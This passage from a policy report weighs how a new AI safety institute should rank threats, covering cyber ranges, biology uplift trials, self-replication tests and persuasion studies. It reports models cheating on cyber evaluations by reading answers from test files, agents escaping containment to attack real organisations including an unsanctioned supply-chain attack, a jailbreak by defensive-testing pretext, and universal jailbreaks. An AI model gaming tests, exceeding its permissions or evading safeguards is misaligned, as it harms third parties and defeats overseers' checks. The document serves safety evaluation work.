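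This is one argument for minimum coverage, which means keeping at least a few people on every serious threat. Coverage also protects the institute against its own bad estimates. If it has put the probability of a threat far too low, someone on staff will still be following the evidence and may notice the mistake. But the institute can spread people only so thinly, because two specialists may be too few to run a demanding test. For some threats, minimum coverage will mean reading other institutes' results, staying in touch with the responsible agency and deciding in advance what evidence would justify a full team.

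The institute should also keep some staff time and money in reserve, unassigned to any threat. Recent experience suggests it will need to. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national-security practitioners about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced its break-in the next day. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, asked readers to keep that timing in mind. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months. An institute that had committed its whole budget in April would have had to take people off other work to study the break-in. However, a reserve delays useful work whenever nothing surprising happens, and the formula cannot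 determine how large it should be.

Neither coverage nor a reserve fully deals with threats that share a cause. A model that becomes much better at hacking raises the probability of both cyberattacks and loss of control, and a test of that skill produces evidence about both. Scoring the threats separately would count only part of the test's value. An institute should instead score the work itself, by adding up *p* × *H* × *r* × *m* for every threat the work provides evidence about and dividing the total by the work's *n* once. The same reasoning applies to a testing platform whose cost several teams share.

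Shared causes also matter when adding up probabilities. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations did no more about AI risk than they were already doing. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warned against such conclusions because the catastrophes are probably correlated and some of the study's categories overlap. For example, AI help with making a biological weapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks".

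### Checking the mandate and access

A government may already have decided part of an institute's ranking. In October 2024 a White House memorandum gave the American institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, before their release, for capabilities that might threaten national security. According to RAND, the tests were to include whether the models could speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons. The memorandum also gave the institute and two government departments 210 days to plan classified evaluations of those threats. The institute would have had to do this work even if its own ranking had put another threat first.

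An institute in that position should still complete its ranking before it considers the mandate. It can then show ministers which threats the mandate leaves out and how highly they scored, and ask for a change if the difference is large.

The institute's access to models affects the score through *r*, so it may change the ranking even when the threats stay the same. Evidence that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen is most useful before release, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. If the institute can test only released models, it should lower *r* for threats that depend on the developer's decision. It need not lower *r* as much for threats that others can counter after release, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

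### Which research specialists would fund

*Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the survey closest to an institute's problem. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated only the areas they knew, marking on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a score out of 25.

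Forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. CBRN evaluations scored 20.22, evaluations of deception and related behaviour 20.19, monitoring of AI agents 19.70, and cyber evaluations 19.13. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. This is encouraging for institutes, which mainly do testing, but the researchers chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own.

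Too few people rated CBRN evaluations (three) and cyber evaluations (four) for the survey to settle which should come first. If one of the three had rated CBRN one point lower for importance, its score would have fallen to about 18.8, below cyber's. Support for testing in general is firmer because more people rated it. The search for hidden capabilities in models scored 18.59 with 16 ratings, and research on evaluation methods scored 17.4 with 14 ratings for importance and 15 for tractability.

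Multiplying ratings instead of quantities also makes a huge threat look only slightly more important than a moderate one. On a five-point scale, the most important area can score at most five times as much as the least important, whereas *H* in the worked example differs by a factor of 100. O'Brien and colleagues also asked what extra money would achieve, but not what a government body could add that universities and companies could not.

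Some important work scored badly on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the supply chain for AI software averaged 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues thought that such work probably needed larger programmes lasting several years. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a summary of the security company's agenda with RAND and others, drew a similar contrast. Its most important priorities tended to require deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions, while its most cost-effective were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. A small institute might reasonably begin with the cost-effective list, since no single organisation could complete the list of most important priorities.

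### Which risks experts fear most

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about risks rather than research. The experts answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers, a procedure called the Delphi method. They rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

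On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49. Concentration of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44. These differences are too small to justify ranking the five threats. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Their estimate fell to 12% in a second scenario, in which governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

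Saeri and colleagues explain that this fall is not an estimate of *r*, because risks with higher starting probabilities have more room to fall and different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask the experts how easily anyone could reduce each risk. The wording of the question also affected the order. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

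*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of a narrower group, 111 American practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Weaknesses in AI systems' own security and humans gradually giving up decisions to AI each drew 39%.

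Neither survey can help an institute choose whether to begin with cyber or CBRN, because both put the two in the same category. Saeri and colleagues combined cyberattacks with every kind of weapon, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave biological and cyber weapons as examples of adversarial misuse. The results therefore also reflect fear of biological weapons, even when they are cited in favour of a cyber mandate.

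### What expert agreement can show

All three surveys put deliberate attacks with AI, or tests for them, near the top. That is good evidence that the threat belongs on an institute's list, and an institute that left it out would need to explain why. It is weaker evidence of how likely the attacks are, because these experts have no record of accurate forecasts on such questions, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The groups also overlap, since Tkeshelashvili co-wrote the Delphi study, as did many of its respondents.

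Disagreement can be just as informative. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 15% to 75%. Using only the median would hide that range, so an institute should calculate its score at both 15% and 75%. Saeri and colleagues likewise found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. They noted that forecasters can start from past cybercrime but have no comparable history for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

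Expert opinion is also less useful the further an institute is from the people surveyed. All the practitioners were based in the United States, and 79% of the Delphi experts came from Europe or North America. Kenya might have more fraud through mobile payments, or fewer people who could act on a warning about a pathogen. An institute there could take a range for *p* from the surveys, but it would have to adjust *H* for its own country and get *r*, *m* and *n* from the agencies, hospitals and companies that would use its work.

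## Starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks

The reasons for starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks are mostly practical. Attackers already use AI, a computer can check whether a test attack succeeded, defenders can use the findings immediately, and most states have a cyber agency that an institute can work with. In the scoring formula, these advantages raise *p* and *r* and lower *n*. The case for starting with cyberattacks depends on how large these advantages are in practice, because none of them makes cyberattacks the gravest threat.

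### Attacks already under way

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers had got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and some of the login details the model reported obtaining did not work. Anthropic published little that outsiders could use to check its figures.

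A year later such attacks were no longer rare. By November 2026 the American cyber agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks, toolkits that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The victims included federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The toolkits do little to conceal their activity, but they can get from first entry to stolen data within minutes, before a human team has decided how to respond.

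Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. One attack, on the Department for Work and Pensions, left some services still offline a week later. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

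The threat is clearly present, but it is harder to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. An attack may count as AI-assisted whether a model ran it or only polished a deceptive email, and organisations may report more attacks once officials tell them what to look for. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. An institute should therefore estimate the extra harm AI causes rather than blame AI for all cybercrime.

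### How a cyber evaluation runs

The simplest cyber evaluation is a single task. Testers put the model on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can wipe after each run, and connect it to a scaffold, the software through which it types commands and reads the replies. They give it a target with a weakness and hide a short string of text, called a flag, that only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read. They also limit how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, the model can use. If it returns the flag before reaching the limit, a program records a success.

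Cyber tests don't need anyone to judge the quality of an answer, unlike tests of a model's advice on pathogens, which need specialists. A small team can therefore repeat the same task many times and run it on every new model. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at it 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

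A real attack requires many such steps, in the right order and on several machines. To test whether a model can do this, the team places it at a starting point in a cyber range and gives it a final goal. The team uses milestones along a planned route to measure how far each attempt got, but counts an attempt as complete only if it reaches the goal.

The completion rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal with a particular model, scaffold and budget. It is not the chance that a real attack would succeed, and a rate based on only ten attempts is imprecise. If a model completes three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate can be alarming, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a true rate of 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network,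 though, an early failure might set off an alarm and spoil later attempts.

Automatic marking can also wrongly record a success when a model finds the flag without using the skill being tested, for example by reading the answer in the test's own files. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of at least the suspicious runs, which uses up some of the time automatic marking saves.

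### What the British institute measured

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

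In May a later version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The rise from three completions to six on the first range could be chance with so few attempts, but the success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. An institute that tests a model only once may miss a large change between versions.

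AISI uses the single tasks to measure the pace of progress. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, for the period since late 2024.

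The revised estimate depends on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks, so it is fairly safe to say that the horizon was doubling in months rather than years. The latest rate is much less certain because the tasks are too easy for the newest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million in the ranges. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

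Officials may also read too much into such figures. Burnham warned that AI could soon build itself without human control, and ITPro traced that warning to AISI's research, including these doubling times. But performance on hacking tasks is weak evidence about whether AI can design its successors. If an institute starts with cyber, people will use its cyber figures to measure AI progress in general, because it has no others.

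### Why Claude Mythos Preview changed cyber policy

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

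The sceptics' comparison weakens the claim that Mythos was exceptional, but it makes the threat look wider. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A government that had dealt only with Anthropic would have missed the gains in other developers' models.

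Ministers needed someone other than the company selling Mythos to tell them how capable it was. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI had early access to the model and had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models. This is a good reason to start testing early, because an institute cannot test a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Governments without access, such as Germany's, had to rely on other people's results.

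The results also changed what governments needed to know, from whether a model could carry out a long attack alone, which was an open question until April, to which defences would stop one. AISI couldn't find this out with The Last Ones, because the range had no active defenders and models weren't penalised for setting off alerts. It concluded that it needed ranges with defences.

### The harder range and its limits

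Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built by December 2026, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building and securing it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

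AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two models had solved this cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models devised and tested their own ideas for getting through, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

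A real network may be harder to break into than the simulated one on which the models got perfect scores. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, it was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

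Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. No person guided the models, and AISI thought that better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve their results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he did not take the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

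One argument against starting with cyber is that models soon saturate the tests, scoring so highly that a test can no longer tell them apart. Zero Energy took five months of work, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A saturated test still establishes a minimum level of ability, and other measurements, such as time and cost, may separate the models. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even so, an institute has to treat new ranges as a recurring cost and include it in *n*. A small institute might do better to borrow a partner's range and add human defenders, or equipment that its own hospitals use, than to build a range from scratch.

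Testing models on real software avoids some of this problem, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. The security company Irregular does this, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. But such a test can produce something an attacker would want.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 companies and governments had to deal with such a finding. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which maintains it, had known of an underlying weakness since 2024, but nobody had worked out how to exploit or fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers at Calif, a security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the foundation's request. By 11 August one of them had found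 a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a website's server. Wiz, another security company, made a discovery independently.

The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, credits Calif's work to both AI tools and human expertise. The researchers, the maintainers and several governments then spent two months preparing fixes in secret. They planned to publish on 22 October but had to publish a day early because details leaked.

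Much of the alarm that followed came from mistaking attempted attacks for successful ones. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by 24 October, and Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, thought exploitation did not look widespread. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes, and later millions. Amazon's security researchers described the flaw as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", but they may have been counting attempts. The British government took 32 services offline while it applied the updates, largely as a precaution.

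Researchers had found serious flaws and attackers had tried to use them, but the evidence from those first days does not establish that many attacks succeeded. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of known flaws, and that he saw no sign that the share was rising. Attackers had become faster, however, needing hours or days where they had once needed months. Daniel added that many of the flaws AI tools report are not real, or are in software that nobody can reach from the internet. An institute that measured danger by counting reported flaws would therefore overestimate it.

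### Findings that help attackers

The PHP flaws also illustrate the objection that cyber research helps attackers as well as defenders. Tom's Hardware noted that one could call the flaws effectively harmless until researchers used AI to make them exploitable, in which case the defenders created the danger they then had to remove.

This is a weak reason to leave such flaws alone, because others are likely to find them. Wiz found them separately, and attackers' tools are improving. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer that restricts its newest model therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year before others can get a similar model without its safeguards. That time helps defenders only if someone uses it to look for weaknesses. AISI looked for them on its own research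 platform, and every model it tried found problems worth fixing.

An institute can limit what attackers learn from it by publishing completion rates and keeping the methods private. If it tests real software, it also needs an agreed way to tell the maintainers about flaws before anyone else. Irregular withheld the technical details of its findings because some of the flaws might still exist in systems in use. Secrecy is imperfect, however, and Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement.

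The tests can also do harm. In 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, in 122 runs with seven models, when its staff discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face from a cyber test in July, and both incidents show that isolation can fail. A new institute with little experience of containing agents should start with less capable models or simpler tasks, so cyber work will be slower to start than its supporters may assume.

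### Sharing the work with a cyber agency

Another objection is that the institute would duplicate the national cyber agency's work. The NCSC already publishes projections of AI-enabled threats, and those in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* run to 2028. Cyber agencies also have contacts with companies, records of real attacks and the authority to issue warnings.

Zero Energy shows how AISI and the NCSC can divide the work. AISI had the models, the ability to test them with safeguards off, and three years of earlier results. The NCSC helped review the network's design. When AISI published the result, Haigh explained in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) what it meant for British organisations. Help Net Security reported that he told them to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Using AISI's estimates for open models, he also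 warned that abilities like Astra's would probably become freely available during 2027, which the NCSC could not have forecast from records of past attacks.

Haigh told organisations to patch quickly, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups, and he acknowledged that none of this advice was new. CISA and the Swiss and Irish agencies gave similar advice. The British measurements made the advice more urgent and helped to date the threat, but there is no good evidence yet of how many organisations acted sooner because of them. An institute should keep *r* modest until it has such evidence.

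A new public body has even less room to contribute by searching for software flaws. Companies found the PHP flaws, and existing cyber agencies spread the warning. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* reports that India's computer emergency team issued an advisory on the day of the fix and that the US National Security Agency recommended taking vulnerable systems offline if their owners could not update them promptly. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* says OpenAI brought in several American government offices beforehand. An institute that hunted for flaws would be joining many well-paid specialists. It would probably add more by measuring models, where its access and independence matter.

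### Rarer and graver threats

A team that spends its first year on hacking isn't studying pathogens, and a successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory plans for recreating a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is only one step towards a weapon. In CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, listed chemical and biological weapons among the potentially catastrophic risks her agency was tracking.

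Supporters of starting with cyberattacks can reply that a cyber team gains skills it will need later, such as getting the best performance from a model, containing an agent and negotiating access. Its tests of hacking skill also provide evidence about loss of control. This reply is good for loss of control and weaker for biology, where the team can reuse its methods for handling models but not its knowledge of networks.

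Britain's AISI has never worked on cyber alone, so its record is not conclusive evidence for starting there. By May 2024, it had tested models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and it has since studied more than 30 frontier systems across these and other domains. Its results show that cyber testing can produce useful findings quickly, but not how an institute would fare if it started with cyber alone.

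Britain's openness about cyber also weakens the case for new institutes to start with cyberattacks. AISI publishes its completion rates and doubling times, so other governments can read them for free. It publishes much less about its work on dangerous biology and chemistry, for good reason. A new institute can therefore learn more from AISI about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. It would still have to find out how its own country's hospitals and power companies would cope with an attack, because tests on British cyber ranges cannot show this.

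### When cyber first is the better choice

Starting with cyberattacks makes most sense where the national cyber agency can act on findings about AI but has no team that tests models, because *m* and *r* are then both fairly high. If the agency already tests new models well, the institute could lend it a few specialists and put its own first team on something else. If the agency struggles to do even basic work, the government should probably spend the money on the agency first, since the most common weaknesses are old ones.

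The institute also needs suitable models to test. Pre-deployment access is best because it gives defenders the most time to prepare. Without it, the institute can still test open models, which criminals can use too. Those results may lag the frontier by half a year, but they can help a hospital that takes longer than that to replace an old system.

Before its first demanding test, the institute must be able to contain the agents and have a procedure for reporting flaws in real software. It must also budget to replace its tests every year, perhaps more often. If it can afford to build one cyber range but not to replace it, it should use other institutes' results and focus on helping local defenders apply them.

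The rarer threats still need minimum coverage, which could come from a defence laboratory, a health authority or a partner institute that has agreed to share its findings. Biology is the better place to start if the cyber agency already tests new models and nobody in government can judge a model's advice on pathogens.

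## Starting with broad capability evaluation

An institute can build a standing set of tests in several domains and run it on every important model, rather than choosing one threat. The domains might include hacking, biology, persuasion and the ability to work for long periods without help. The teams testing these domains share methods for getting a model's best performance, isolating it while it works, and analysing what it did. People usually call this capability evaluation, though it normally includes some propensity and safeguard tests too.

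AISI has worked this way almost from the start, but it also grew quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers, over twice the entire staff of the American institute at about that time.

The methods vary greatly in cost. The cheapest are sets of questions that a program marks. Long written tasks, such as a plan for an experiment, need specialists to devise a marking scheme. Agent tasks need a realistic simulated environment, and studies of people require recruiting and paying participants and sometimes a laboratory. AISI uses all of these methods, but not every method in every domain.

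### Capabilities that arrive at different times

The main argument for breadth is that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous ability models will acquire next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, provides the best evidence of how uneven progress has been. Early in 2024, models overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions but completed only about a tenth of apprentice-level cyber tasks. No model completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. An institute that opened in early 2024 with only a cyber team would have correctly told ministers that models were poor hackers but would have known nothing about their ability in biology, while one with only a biology team would have been unprepared for the cyber results of 2026.

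Breadth also helps because several threats draw on the same general skills. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. An agent that can plan, use tools and recover from mistakes for an hour is better at moving through a network, collecting genetic sequences from databases and renting a server. When these skills improve, several threats can grow at once, and an institute with one team would measure only part of the change.

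These two arguments are in tension. If general skill drives every threat, a cyber team's results should give some warning about biology, and further tests add less. If abilities arrive unevenly, the cyber results give little warning. AISI's data partly support both arguments, since performance rose in every domain it tested but models reached expert level at different times. A sharp rise in one domain is a good reason to test the others, but it can't replace those tests.

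The case is stronger for safeguards, because a model's general capability predicts very little about how well they work. AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well their safeguards resisted attacks, and found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation. AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took an expert ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of request, so an institute that tested only the biological safeguards would probably have overestimated how well the second model was protected.

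### What a shared platform saves

The financial argument for breadth is that teams can share equipment and engineers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate team for each domain needs 15 staff-years, including its own isolated computers and analysis software. A common platform takes 10 staff-years to build, after which each domain needs 8.

| Domains | Separate teams, staff-years | Common platform, staff-years |
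|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 18 |
| Two | 30 | 26 |
| Three | 45 | 34 |

The platform takes a one-time effort of 10 staff-years and saves 7 on each domain. The institute therefore loses 3 staff-years overall with one domain, but saves 4 with two and 11 with three.

The result depends on how much of the work the teams can share. A biology team needs laboratory partners and a persuasion team needs thousands of paid participants, and the platform provides neither. If each domain on the platform took 12 staff-years instead of 8, three domains would take 46 in total, slightly more than separate teams, and the platform would not save staff time until the fourth domain.

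A new institute may not have to spend 10 staff-years building a platform, because much of one is available free. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, along with tools for isolating agents, a protocol for getting the best performance from a model and, in June 2026, an Engineering Playbook with parts of the software behind its own evaluations. Separate teams could also use these tools, which reduce the work of every kind of testing, so their availability favours a shared platform less than one might expect.

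A saving also doesn't make the programme affordable, because testing three domains on a shared platform still costs almost twice as much as testing one. In the scoring formula, sharing reduces only *n*, so it can't make a domain worth testing if nobody would use the results.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AISI's biology tests began with more than 280 open-ended questions about experiments and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%. Models also overtook experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in an experiment, first from written descriptions and then, in mid-2025, from photographs.

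Models also help people who aren't scientists. AISI found that their odds of writing a feasible plan to recreate a virus were 4.7 times as high with a model as with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds, the share of people who wrote a feasible plan rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written one, for example, the figure would correspond to about 54% of the group with a model, which is less than three times the share.

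In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, which is much harder than writing a plan for it. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off.

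The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. These results show no sign of uplift, but with only nine successes the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

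Some of the other results favoured the models. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

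The two studies agree more than they appear to. In the trial, models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. AISI had found a similar weakness, with models able to fetch the right sequences from a database but struggling to put them in the right order. It is less clear whether using a model more helps. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship. AISI's result may be partly due to keen participants asking more questions.

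The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It can't establish how much the models of late 2026 would help novices, or how much any model helps someone who already has laboratory training. An institute that had run only the written tests would have seen their more alarming results without the trial's more reassuring ones.

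### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to computers its operators don't control would be much harder to shut down. AISI uses a set of evaluations called RepliBench to test for the skills this would require, which include obtaining a model's weights, acquiring computing power, installing the model on the new machines and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and renting machines from a cloud provider.

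On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models averaged a success rate of more than 60%. Models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

A real attempt at replication would have to complete every stage undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI had seen no evidence in 2025 of models trying to replicate of their own accord. The results are therefore a warning about the separate skills that replication requires. They are also more than a year old. Keeping access to a computer is partly a hacking skill, so the cyber results of 2026 suggest that the later stages may have become easier.

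### Persuasion

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that larger models were more persuasive and that training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. AISI had not yet compared models with people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Several of the researchers work at AISI.

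In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics. The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

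Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by letting debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, about 50 words a message instead of nearly 300, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

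A model also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants talked to the model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model an extra 21.3 pence.

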